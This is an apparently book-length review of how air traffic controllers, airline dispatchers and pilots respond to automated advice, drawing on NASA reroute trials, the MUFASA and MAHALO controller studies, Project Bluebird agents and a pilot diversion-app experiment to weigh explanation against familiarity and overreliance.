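The 71 acceptable routes were 45% of those that staff evaluated. A route counted as acceptable if a coordinator and a dispatcher thought it workable, whether or not anyone went on to request it, so the 45% is not an acceptance rate.

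The figure may also understate how willing staff were to accept routes. They used the "Cancel" button for routes that might become acceptable later and "Reject" for those that were not acceptable at all. If the 156 routes include the 67 cancelled ones, as they seem to, staff rejected only 18, and they approved about 80% of the routes they either approved or rejected. However, they may have cancelled some routes they meant to reject, because the "Reject" button opened a list of questions about their reasons.

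Staff did not evaluate the route for three-quarters of the flights, which McNally and colleagues attribute to limited staffing. A better explanation would not have helped with advice that nobody had time to open, though a shorter one might have helped staff get through more of the list.

When staff did evaluate routes, a larger time saving does not seem to have made them more likely to find a route acceptable. The acceptable routes made up 45% of those evaluated but only 39% of the potential minutes saved. They saved an average of about 6.6 minutes each, compared with about 8.6 for the rest. The number of minutes is therefore unlikely to have determined staff's decisions, though the averages don't prove that staff distrusted large savings. A bigger shortcut may pass closer to a storm or cross more busy airspace, and either could outweigh another two minutes.

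### What the savings figure left out

The estimated time savings were probably accurate. The software calculated the flying time along the old and the new route in the same way, so most errors affected both and cancelled out. Staff rejected a route mainly because it crossed a stream of arriving aircraft, conflicted with a standard reroute already in force, passed too close to weather, or went through a congested sector.

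Staff knew a lot about the arrival streams that was not built into the software. Aircraft landing at Dallas merge and descend in certain sectors, and a shortcut through them can be acceptable in a quiet hour but unworkable in a busy one. NASA deliberately left these routes in the list because controllers might sometimes approve them. The staff could tell when controllers wouldn't. They were judging the difficulty the change would cause the controller, which was not reflected in the number of minutes saved.

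They also needed to know what was happening elsewhere in the operation. NASA first installed the display in a weather planning room next to the main floor, but soon found that users could not evaluate routes properly there, so it moved the display to the desk where the airline coordinated with air traffic control.

NASA responded to the rejections mostly by changing the advice. It modified the software to discard routes through narrow gaps in the weather, such as those less than 25 nautical miles wide, and began looking for ways to filter out shortcuts through busy arrival sectors. It also added a display of the standard reroutes that applied to each flight. Only the display gave users a better explanation. The other changes were meant to remove advice that users would have rejected, which could raise the acceptance rate without making anyone more willing to accept a given route.

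When asked how useful the software had been in finding a better route for a particular flight, users answered "very useful" 39 times, "moderately useful" 15 times and never "not useful". But there was no version with less information for comparison, so neither these answers nor the 45% can show what the display contributed.

### Congestion on the display, and a rule about it

The software did not avoid congested sectors when it calculated a route. It showed the congestion and left the decision to staff. McNally and colleagues concluded that staff paid attention to this information, because only three of the 83 routes they rated acceptable were predicted to enter an over-capacity sector within 30 minutes. (The 83 include 12 that staff had created themselves.)

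However, the airline's staff had been told not to accept such routes. American and the local control centre had agreed on this before the trial so that controllers would not get extra requests when they were already busy. The congestion display may have persuaded the staff, or it may only have helped them apply this rule.

McNally and colleagues do not report what percentage of all the proposed routes led into a congested sector within 30 minutes. If it was only 4%, staff who ignored the display would still have accepted about three such routes in 83. Congestion was among the main reasons for rejection, so staff clearly used the information some of the time, but it is hard to say how often.

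The count of three may be too low because it comes only from the ten flights where the new route was predicted to meet congestion and the route actually flown did not. A separate group of 65 contains flights that had congestion on both routes and flights that had it on neither. Most of that group had none, but some of the others may also have been due to enter a congested sector within 30 minutes.

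### From an acceptable route to a cleared one

After a coordinator found a route acceptable, several other people had to agree. The coordinator printed a screenshot and carried it to the dispatcher. A dispatcher who approved the route could send it to the crew, who could then request it from the controller by radio. The route could fail, or the saving could shrink, at any of these steps.

For 19 of the 71 acceptable routes, users' comments show that someone sent the route to the crew or raised it with air traffic control. McNally and colleagues attribute 11 actual reroutes, saving 78 minutes in total, to the software. For many of the other 60, there is no sign that anyone asked for the route, so they cannot be counted as refusals. On one day, the dispatchers were working at another site and could not coordinate any requests. A coordinator approved similar shortcuts for four flights that day.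 Controllers gave one of the four nearly the same route anyway, saving 7.6 minutes, and the other three flew their longer routes.

The savings usually shrank while people were deciding, because the aircraft kept flying along its old route. One user reported that a saving of 2.9 minutes had fallen to 1.2 by the time the change took effect. For the routes that staff eventually approved, the delay before they first looked typically reduced the saving by a few minutes, and occasionally by around ten. A flight that turned less than a minute after approval kept almost all of its roughly 23-minute saving.

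A dispatcher who reads "saves 6 minutes" may therefore be approving a saving that no longer exists. NASA added a setting that calculated the route from a point several minutes ahead, to allow for the time people needed to coordinate. In the Easton example, the message could read "saves 6 minutes if you turn by 17:00, 4 if you turn by 17:05". This makes the cost part longer, but it shows the dispatcher how long they have to check the rest.

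NASA's Traffic Aware Strategic Aircrew Requests (TASAR) shortens the process by letting pilots run the route search. Its software looks for route or altitude changes that save time or fuel, and checks them against nearby traffic, weather and restricted airspace. The pilot can then request a change that the controller is more likely to approve.

The pilot sees the saving, but the controller usually hears little more than the requested change. A controller has no particular reason to care that the flight will save 200 kg of fuel, and explaining this would take up time on a busy frequency. The controller needs to know whether the new route creates a conflict, sends the aircraft into a crowded sector or requires a call to a colleague. American's coordinators tried to anticipate the same objections when they turned down shortcuts through the Dallas arrivals. Judging from how the two systems work,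 an explanation that suits the pilot would be a poor one for the controller, and TASAR's traffic check may do more to get a request approved than any reason the pilot could add. A controller could still turn down a conflict-free request because of plans for other aircraft that are not in the cockpit software's data.

### Required and recommended routes

An airline may also follow a route because of who issued it. When storms block a busy part of US airspace, the FAA's command center can issue standard reroutes for whole groups of flights and label them "required" or "recommended". Airlines must comply with a required reroute unless they get an exception, but they only have to consider a recommended one.

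The advisory typically gives the reason in a word or two, such as "weather", and then gives the routes in full. The airline has to work out the extra time and fuel itself. Dispatchers normally file a required route despite this thin explanation. If airlines comply with required routes more often than recommended ones, the obvious reason is that the routes are labelled "required".

The trial at American Airlines is consistent with this. One of the main reasons staff rejected shortcuts was conflict with a standard reroute, even though the software had calculated each shortcut for a particular flight and the standard reroute covered many flights. The staff had a good estimate of the savings, but they still lacked permission to leave the official route. The rule about congested sectors may have had a similar effect.

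Acceptance rates can't be compared directly between systems that apply advice by default and systems that require the controller to press a button. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes how the tower aid at Alicante puts a new aircraft sequence into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time. A log would then show that the controller had accepted the advice, even if he or she had been looking elsewhere.

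To separate the effect of the label ("required" or "recommended") from that of the explanation, researchers would have to vary them independently. Suppose an airline receives 50 required routes with a page of reasons each, and 50 recommended routes with one line each. It flies 48 of the required routes and 30 of the recommended ones. The page of reasons might account for the difference, or it might have had no effect. If half of the recommended routes had also come with a page of reasons, and the airline had flown 15 of the 25 in each half, the longer explanation would have made no difference to the recommended routes. The label would then better explain the high compliance with the required ones.

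Reasons can help an airline argue for an exception even when compliance is compulsory. During the 2012 trial, American's staff used the software to request shortcuts for three flights and then asked the command center to lift the reroute in force. The weather had moved far enough east that flights no longer needed it. One user estimated that this probably saved later flights 40 to 45 minutes of detours. Dispatchers could more easily notice when the reason for a required route had gone if the route came with the position of the storms and the time of the radar image.

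## Conflict advice for air traffic controllers: explanation compared with a familiar strategy

A controller with two converging aircraft has less time to decide than a dispatcher, who can often take several minutes over a reroute. The controller usually already has an idea of how to keep the aircraft apart. If software recommends a different solution, an explanation may help the controller understand it without making them more willing to accept it.

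En route, controllers keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict when they are predicted to come closer than both limits at the same time. The controller resolves the conflict by changing the heading, altitude or speed of one or both aircraft.

Suppose flight A is heading east and flight B north, at the same altitude. Both are flying at 450 knots and are 30 miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in four minutes. (This invented example ignores wind and the time an aircraft takes to turn.) B can turn 20° left to pass behind A or 20° right to pass in front, and either way they come no closer than 7.4 miles. A 15° turn in either direction leaves 5.5 miles, which is still legal. Slowing B by 30 knots leaves only about 1.5 miles.

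Most conflicts have several safe solutions. If the software recommends a 20° left turn and the controller would rather turn aircraft B 15° right, both are correct.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed the solution space diagram, a display that shows which solutions are safe. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a Delft doctoral thesis, describes a simplified version for en-route control. When the controller clicks on an aircraft, a ring appears around it, and each point on the ring stands for a heading. Headings that lead to a conflict within two minutes are red, and those that lead to one in two to five minutes are yellow. For flight B, the ring would be yellow from about 347° to 013° and clear elsewhere. If the software recommends 20° left, an orange line points to 340°, in the clear part of the ring.

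The ring shows the controller that 340° is safe and due north is not, but it doesn't show why the software recommended 340° over 020°. It helps the controller check the advice but also makes alternatives easier to find, so a clearer ring could lower acceptance even when the advice is good.

### The controller's own solution, presented as automation

MUFASA, a European research project, tested whether controllers would accept advice from software that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such software existed, so the researchers secretly replayed the controllers' own solutions as the software's advice.

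Sixteen controllers from Shannon, Ireland, took part. Twelve worked en-route sectors, three were en-route trainees near the end of their training, and one worked in a tower. In the first week, they resolved conflicts by hand in 16 two-minute scenarios, which were made by rotating four scenarios to four different angles and renaming the waypoints.

In the fourth week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was automated advice. Half the time, the advice was the controller's own earlier solution. The other half, it was a colleague's valid solution that moved a different aircraft, used a different kind of instruction or turned the aircraft the other way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and could do something else if they rejected it. The researchers had told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not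 be the best solution. The controllers said they had not recognised the replays.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 5.7 seconds |

Controllers accepted significantly more of their own solutions (F(1,15) = 10.6, p = 0.005) and responded to them significantly faster. They also gave them higher ratings for agreement. (The thesis counts 512 pieces of advice, although 16 controllers with 16 scenarios each should have received 256. The percentages fit the larger number, so each controller probably worked through more runs than the description suggests.)

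The ring looked the same whoever had devised the solution, so a better explanation can't account for the 18-point gap. But familiar advice may need less explanation. A controller who always sends the northbound aircraft behind the eastbound one will immediately see the point of that advice, but may have to work out the reason for doing the opposite. We therefore can't tell from MUFASA whether controllers rejected their colleagues' solutions because they found them puzzling or preferred their own.

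Traffic made almost as much difference as familiarity. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice before accepting it. They also reported more agreement with the advice in heavy traffic, so they may have welcomed any workable solution. All the advice was safe, so accepting it without much thought did no harm in this simulation. In a real sector, a high acceptance rate at the busiest times would be a reason to check whether controllers were still evaluating the advice.

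### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays, though they should have accepted nearly all of them if they simply preferred their own way of working. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a December 2015 conference paper, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the cause with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. They considered whether controllers were inconsistent or biased against automation, and whether the display was at fault.

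To test consistency, the researchers had each controller resolve the same right-angle conflict four times. Ten of the 14 solved it the same way every time, but this count is generous because a controller had to meet only one of four definitions of "the same way". Only three controllers turned the same aircraft to the right every time.

Westin's thesis, which pooled data from its three simulations, found that controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, but less consistent about the direction of the turn and the exact heading. A controller might always send B behind A, but do it one day by turning B left and another day by turning A left. A replay of the first solution would look wrong to the same controller on the second day. If controllers would repeat a particular manoeuvre only about three times in four, they would be expected to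 reject roughly a quarter of their own solutions.

The evidence for bias against automation is weaker. Five experienced controllers received advice that the researchers attributed sometimes to automation and sometimes to another controller. On questionnaires they favoured the human adviser, but their decisions to accept or reject advice showed no such preference. A study of five people could have detected only a very strong bias.

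### Making the safe options easier to see

The nine trainees tested the display. The MUFASA ring showed safe headings only at the aircraft's current speed. A controller had to scroll through the speeds in steps of ten knots to see what would happen if the aircraft slowed down. A fuller version showed every speed at once and marked the unsafe combinations of heading and speed as triangles. The shape of a triangle also indicated where the other aircraft was.

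The trainees thought the triangles helped them better understand why the software had suggested a solution, but the display had little effect on how they responded to the advice. Both versions gave access to the same information, so the study tested whether controllers benefit from seeing it sooner rather than from getting more of it.

The triangles did lead the trainees to resolve more conflicts by changing speed, or speed and heading together, presumably because they could now see that this would work. This made the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar advice less reliable, because each trainee's "own" solutions came from sessions with the simpler ring. A trainee who could see all the speeds might have preferred different ones.

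Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues (2014) ran an earlier Delft experiment with 12 aerospace students, reported in *Effects of transparency on the acceptance of automated resolution advisories*. They expected people to accept more advice if the system revealed some of its inner workings. Averaged over all the conflicts, transparency again had no significant effect on acceptance, but its effect varied significantly with conflict geometry (how the two aircraft were converging).

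An invented example shows how both results can be true. If a more transparent display raised acceptance from 60% to 75% for aircraft meeting head-on and lowered it from 75% to 60% for aircraft crossing at right angles, the average of the two rates would stay at 67.5%. A designer who looked only at that average would conclude that the display had no effect on acceptance.

Goritzlehner and colleagues called their experiment exploratory and proposed a larger one with professional controllers. Students may respond differently from professionals because they have not spent years resolving conflicts in a particular way, so their responses do not show whether an explanation can overcome an established habit.

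*Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (2019) compared two groups with 16 participants in total. One group's display stated the variables the automation used in its reasoning, while the other group had to infer them from what was on the screen. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants could also preview the automated solution and compare it with their own, but neither group made full use of this. Some of Ternus's pilots similarly forgot that they could open the page behind a message. A comparison tool can't be expected to affect acceptance if people don't use it.

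These studies had 9, 12 and 16 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. But together they make it unlikely that showing more of the problem or the reasoning reliably raises acceptance by a large amount.

### Not understood, or understood and disliked

One account of why controllers refuse good advice is that they don't understand it. For example, the software may have accounted for a third aircraft that the controller has overlooked, so its recommendation looks pointless to the controller. A competing account is that controllers understand the advice but would rather use a different manoeuvre or leave a wider gap.

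Controllers may reject unfamiliar advice because it puzzles them or because they dislike it, and an explanation should have a different effect in each case. Suppose they accept 80% of familiar advice and 55% of unfamiliar advice. If the unfamiliar advice puzzles them, a good explanation should bring the 55% closer to 80%. If they dislike it, the explanation should leave acceptance at 55%, or even lower it by making clear how far the software's plan differs from theirs.

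To tell the accounts apart, an experiment has to vary the explanation and the familiarity of the advice together. The European project MAHALO, which followed MUFASA, did this on a larger scale than the trainee study. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, describe simulations in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, 32 of whom provided usable data. (A later summary of the project, by many of the same researchers, gives 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

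Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controllers received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. The researchers based it on consistent patterns in each controller's solutions because they did not have enough data to train a reliable model of each individual. Group advice came from a machine-learning model trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little extra distance as possible, regardless of the controllers' preferences.

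They combined each source with three displays:

- A line showing the recommended heading.
- The line and a solution space diagram.
- The line, the diagram and a short text explaining the solution, including the distance it was meant to leave between the two aircraft.

Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. This scale records partial acceptance as well as full acceptance and rejection. For example, a controller who changes a 15° turn to 20° has accepted the software's strategy but wants a wider gap.

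The source of the advice significantly affected acceptance, agreement and how similar controllers thought the solution was to their own. The intended distance was particularly important for the optimised advice. Controllers responded more favourably when it was close to the distance they normally aimed for. In the example of flights A and B, a controller who likes to leave 7 miles might dislike a 15° turn that leaves 5.5, although both distances are legal.

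Explanation had no overall effect. The later summary, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), reports that its effect depended on how well the advice matched the controller. When the display gave more information about the intended distance, controllers could more easily compare it with the distance they preferred, and a closer match led to a more positive response. Such an explanation would make some controllers more willing to accept a solution and others less willing, which could explain why the average did not change.

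This suggests that controllers understood the advice and disliked it. Without the explanation, some may have accepted a 5.5-mile gap because they had not noticed how narrow it was.

The MAHALO explanations mainly showed what the software was aiming for. A controller who reads "5.5 miles" learns that the software aims for a smaller gap than the controller's usual 7, but gets no reason to accept it. A line such as "a wider turn would bring B close to a third aircraft" would give a reason. Controllers might come to prefer advice they first disliked if the explanation mentioned a consequence they had not thought of, but MAHALO's three displays were not designed to test this.

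### What an explanation can do in each case

When a controller is puzzled by a recommendation, an explanation can supply the missing fact. Naming the third aircraft may be enough, because the controller can look at it on the radar and judge whether it matters. A full account of the algorithm would take longer to read and would probably help less.

When controllers understand the advice but dislike it, more detail about the same plan probably won't help. The software can instead explain why it selected that plan, or it can let the controller change the plan, as the MAHALO display did. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers generally appreciated this flexibility, and argue that it is worthwhile even when a controller makes an optimal solution slightly worse.

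Another option is to give controllers the advice they would have chosen themselves. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personal advice with little explanation worked best. Advice that followed the whole group's preferences did not increase acceptance. They write that "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required," but the right thing here is largely what the controller would have done. A familiar strategy, like a persuasive explanation, can therefore make wrong advice easier to accept. If the controller tends to overlook slow climbers, software that copies the controller's habits may overlook them too, and the controller is unlikely to notice. Westin warns in the thesis that personalised systems can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform.

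Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that software look for the best solution rather than merely imitate the controller. They also suggest that it take individual preferences into account where it can, and explain any recommendation that departs from them. Controllers would then get explanations when they are most likely to need them, and wouldn't have to read reasons for something they were about to do anyway.

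They also recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. To accept later advice, the controller has to abandon a decision, and may take the advice as criticism. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* tested software that stepped in when controllers made too many decisions that complicated their own task. The software improved safety and efficiency compared with working without support, but when it gave more support, participants became more frustrated and accepted less of that support. Explaining the recommended heading would not have removed an objection to being corrected.

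### Agents that show which aircraft they consider relevant

Two papers from 2026 look at explanation for software agents that plan the traffic in a whole sector. Both come from Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project runs its agents in a detailed simulation of UK airspace. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence needed to show that the simulation is realistic, but leaves the explainability of the agents for later work.

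Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk uses rules to select one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculates plans for all the aircraft together. When a controller selected an aircraft, the display circled the others that the agent treated as limiting what that aircraft could safely do. Falcon's display also drew its plans as lines on the radar screen.

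The circles exposed a weakness in Hawk's reasoning. Hawk had marked one aircraft, TomJet, as relevant because a faster aircraft was catching up with it. The controllers called the 12-knot difference in speed "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft following one another.

The controllers disagreed with Hawk because they understood what it was doing. The explanation was still useful. Hawk's instructions alone would have shown that it was controlling the traffic oddly, but the circles also showed which judgement its designers needed to correct. The sliders in NASA's ground station had a similar benefit when operators kept changing the weight on distance.

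On another occasion, the controllers could see what Hawk was doing but could not find the reason on the display. Hawk had turned an aircraft off its route and did not send it back when they thought it should. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," one said, meaning that Hawk was still giving the aircraft headings to fly. A refusal in such a case would fit both accounts, because the controllers did not understand the decision and also thought it was poor controlling.

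Falcon's plans gave controllers more information, but also more to read. One controller said that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, whereas Falcon also showed its intentions for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Trust depended on performance too. A controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency doesn't guarantee trust, but lets controllers decide whether an agent deserves it.

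These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, and the controllers watched the agents and were given no advice to accept or reject. They also had time to discuss a 12-knot difference, and they might not have that time when working a busy sector.

### Intent on the screen, reasons on request

Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, propose showing controllers less information during live work. Their agent, Mallard, is still in development and is meant for airspace where aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes. It chooses from a ranked list of standard solutions. For instance, if two aircraft meet head-on at the same altitude, it first tries moving each to a parallel lane, then tries having one descend. It simulates each solution before recommending it, to check that it does not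 cause another conflict.

During live control, the screen would show Mallard's planned path for each aircraft, the planned points for issuing instructions, and any conflicts, along with suggested solutions. It would show why Mallard selected one solution over another only if the controller asked. For training and later review, a separate display would let controllers replay each conflict step by step, including how Mallard classified it and which solution it selected.

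Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested their effectiveness with controllers. The MAHALO results offer some support for the idea. Cocchioni and colleagues expect controllers in urgent situations to want any workable solution, and think they need to know only how far apart it will keep the aircraft. A controller could check that distance by looking at Mallard's intended routes, without reading a justification.

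However, the comments on Falcon suggest that leaving out the reasons may not make Mallard's live screen simple enough. That controller found it hard to interpret the agent's intentions for many aircraft at once, which Mallard's screen would also show. It might help to show only the aircraft affected by the next recommendation, with the rest available on request.

Controllers might not ask for the agent's reasons when they need them, which is also a risk with the detail pages in IPAS. They have little cause to ask about a recommendation that looks like what they would do themselves, even if the agent has misjudged the situation.

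Mallard's recommendations may often look familiar to controllers because its designers took the solutions from expert controllers. In early walkthroughs, UK controllers said that its logic broadly matched their own reasoning. The reasons it gives should also be short, since it can name a standard solution and the type of conflict it is for. But Westin found that controllers disagreed about how to resolve the same conflict, so a single ranked list will suit some better than others. Kent and colleagues suggest recording which solutions controllers would have preferred and why. This would help show whether a controller refused a recommendation out of personal habit or because of something about the sector that Mallard had not taken into account.

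## Showing pilots the evidence before, or instead of, a recommendation

Mallard's designers plan to show controllers a recommendation first and the reasons only on request. Some researchers would show pilots the reasons first, or leave out the recommendation. They argue that even a well-explained recommendation supports only the last step of a decision, but pilots mostly need help with the earlier steps.

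### Working backward from an answer

A captain who reads "Divert to Norwood" gets the conclusion before thinking about the problem. To test it, the captain has to reason backward to the weather, fuel and runway data that should support it. Crews using FORDEC work in the opposite order, from facts through options and risks to a decision.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) collects the objections to showing a recommendation first. Reasoning backward from a recommendation is prone to error, and people find it hard to combine the recommendation with information that only they have. An explanation may not help, because it usually covers only the factors the software used. If the software has no traffic data, its explanation for choosing Norwood won't show that every other flight to Easton is diverting there too.

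A designer could hide the recommendation until the pilot has decided. In experiments in other fields, this reduced overreliance, but users disliked it and got no help while they were deciding.

The main argument for recommendations is that they save time. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, reports that a crew can take up to 20 minutes to choose an alternate airport. At 450 knots, the aircraft flies 150 nautical miles in that time, so an airport within reach at the start may be out of reach by the time the crew decides.

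Forward and backward reasoning are also less distinct than they sound. *Resilience Through Appropriation*, by Zhang, Storath and colleagues, describes a well-known model in which an expert thinks of one option that seems to fit, mentally runs through it to look for faults, and considers another only if it has some. The pilots interviewed for the paper said they did much the same when time was short. A pilot in a hurry may therefore test a single airport whether or not the software recommends one. With a recommendation, that airport comes from the software rather than the pilot, which matters most when the pilot's own first idea would have drawn on knowledge the software lacks.

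### One table of airports, four versions

For the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. All but two were first officers, and their median experience was 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet app, with eight pilots per version. Every version had a map and a table listing each nearby airport's runway, weather, services, flying time and fuel on arrival.

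| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Not available | Table without colours or advice |
| Recommendations | Not available | Table with highlights, sorted by the app's rating, with up to three airports recommended |
| Hints | Table with highlights | Table with highlights adjusted to the emergency, sorted by flying time |
| Hints, then recommendations | Table with highlights | Same as the recommendations version |

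The highlights were yellow or red cells that marked where an airport only just met a criterion or failed it. The app might leave a crosswind of 16 knots unmarked in normal flight but highlight it after an engine failure. In the recommendations version, the highlights served as an explanation, so a red crosswind cell at Westbury would help show why the app had ranked Norwood higher. The hints version had no ranking to explain, and the same cell was only a prompt for the pilot to consider the crosswind.

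The hints version left out the advice and also gave pilots the table earlier than the recommendations version did. No group had the plain table in normal flight. Any benefit of the hints could therefore have come from a few extra minutes with the data.

Each pilot handled three diversions in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers had discussed the scenarios with four other pilots.

- An engine failed after take-off from Geneva for London. The app favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, and the researchers expected pilots to agree.
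- A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and Munich. The app favoured Casablanca, although the four advisers had said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or return to Tenerife.
- A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The app favoured Hanover, the usual alternate. But other Hamburg flights would also go there, and the app had no traffic data.

The Hamburg scenario came from a real event that a pilot described in the earlier interviews. He had landed at an airport along the way because he expected Hanover to be busy, and Hanover did fill up.

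The researchers told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. The pilots thought aloud and said where they would divert, but did not have to fly there.

### Who thought of the traffic at Hanover?

After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle. For the heart attack, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain table. Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. A log would record almost perfect acceptance of the app's advice in both emergencies, even though pilots who never saw the advice made nearly the same choices.

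The Hamburg closure divided them:

| | Plain table | Recommendations | Hints | Hints, then recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gave traffic as a reason against Hanover | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

When pilots asked about traffic, the researchers told them, as air traffic control would have, that Hanover was running out of room. All of those pilots then went elsewhere.

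Zhang and colleagues count the choices in the top row as overreliance, although pilots with the plain table or the hints had no recommendation to rely on. They compared each of the other versions with the plain table using a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Only the recommendations version produced significantly more of these choices (p = 0.02).

The objection to recommendations depends on how they compare with hints, and the paper does not report that comparison. Applying the same test to its counts gives p = 0.30 for recommendations against hints (six pilots against four), and p = 0.16 for recommendations against hints followed later by recommendations (six against three). The study is therefore fair evidence that recommendations led pilots to overlook the traffic more often than a plain table did, but it does not establish that hints were safer than recommendations.

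Even the comparison with the plain table depends on how success is measured. Two pilots with the plain table avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, and gave no sign of having thought about traffic. If success means thinking of the missing fact, five pilots succeeded with the plain table and two with the recommendations version, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.16).

In the recommendations group, none of the five pilots who considered the app's suggested airports mentioned traffic, while two of the three who ignored the suggestions did. This fits the objection, but pilots who ignore advice may also be the kind who would have thought of the traffic anyway.

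Hints can also push pilots towards an airport. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with braking rated "medium to good", and the app's hints marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many pilots with hints found the red hard to ignore, even though they considered the braking acceptable, and one said the red was why she had looked at Hanover. A designer who removes the recommendation still has to decide which values turn red, and a badly chosen threshold can favour one airport almost as a ranking would.

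### Did recommendations save time?

After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three kinds of AI support than with the plain table. On average, they were 85 seconds faster with recommendations (p = 0.066), 99 seconds faster with hints (p = 0.025) and 119 seconds faster with both (p = 0.006). Decision times did not differ reliably among the three.

In the heart attack case, which was the most urgent, recommendations alone saved no time. Most pilots looked at the nearest airport and checked that it was suitable, which they could do quickly with a plain table. Pilots who had hints first and then recommendations were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). After the Hamburg closure, pilots were in no hurry, and decision times were similar with every version.

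Zhang and colleagues started timing when the pilot opened the app or switched it to emergency mode, and by then pilots with hints had already spent a couple of minutes with the table. Spending that time earlier could still help on a real flight, since a crew usually has attention to spare in cruise and little in an emergency. But the times don't show that a pilot who first sees the hints in an emergency would decide as fast as one who sees a recommendation.

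The preparation also easily lost its value. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by the time they turned to the diversion, the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess the airports. On the way to Hamburg, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but the closure required a convenient airport near the destination.

### Confirmation, fallback and negotiation

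The 16 pilots who received recommendations made 48 decisions in total. The researchers identified three ways the pilots used the advice, based on what they said aloud. The counts are minimums because pilots did not voice everything they thought.

| Strategy | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Confirmation: the pilot already had a favourite and was reassured when the app recommended it | 12 |
| Fallback: the pilot rejected his or her own options and then took the app's | 3 |
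| Negotiation: the pilot edited the criteria to see how the recommendations changed | 5 |

Half of the confirmations came from pilots in the heart attack scenario who had used the hints beforehand. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca for any urgent problem, and the app also recommended it. The recommendation probably didn't change where they went, but it may have saved them some checking.

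A pilot who picks the airport with the fewest red cells and then sees the app rank it first has consulted the same data twice. If the weather report behind those cells is old, the pilot's choice and the app's ranking could both be wrong. The app's agreement should reassure pilots more when they have based their choice on other information, such as a recent radio call or knowledge of the airport.

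With fallback, the advice does change the outcome. A pilot who has looked for faults in three familiar airports knows what is wrong with each, but may know much less about the fourth, which the app suggests. The pilot could choose the recommended airport because they have examined it least.

Some pilots negotiated because they disagreed with the preset criteria, and others because the app had not recommended the airport they wanted. They removed or relaxed criteria they considered unimportant. When the app recommended their preferred airport, pilots took this as confirmation.

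A pilot who negotiates with the app by changing its criteria may be testing the advice or only seeking approval, depending on the reasons for the changes. Suppose the app scores Norwood at 80 and Westbury at 65, after deducting 10 points from Westbury for the crosswind and 8 for the wet runway. A captain who wants Westbury removes the crosswind criterion, which raises Westbury to 75, and then the runway criterion, which raises it to 83 and puts it first. The final screen looks the same whatever the captain's reasons. If the captain had good grounds for discounting both problems, the exercise has shown that nothing else in the app's data counts heavily against Westbury. If the captain removed the criteria only because they kept Westbury from winning, the new ranking adds no support beyond the captain's own preference.

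Negotiating with the app by editing its criteria can test a pilot's choice of airport. One pilot reconsidered his choice after he could not get the app to recommend it whatever he changed. But editing the criteria can't reveal a factor that the app doesn't include, such as the traffic at Hanover. One participant suggested adding a blank column where pilots could enter such factors themselves.

The app could make negotiation more honest by recording the changes. A note such as "Westbury ranks first only if you ignore the crosswind and the wet runway" would remind the captain what the agreement depends on, and the other pilot could question it.

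### Pilots want to rely on the advice and to check it

In the 2024 interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of information as the app's greatest benefit. They were divided about recommendations, which 17 found helpful or suggested adding and 11 rejected or found unhelpful. All of them accepted the highlights. One pilot who had used the hints felt he was using the system and not the other way round.

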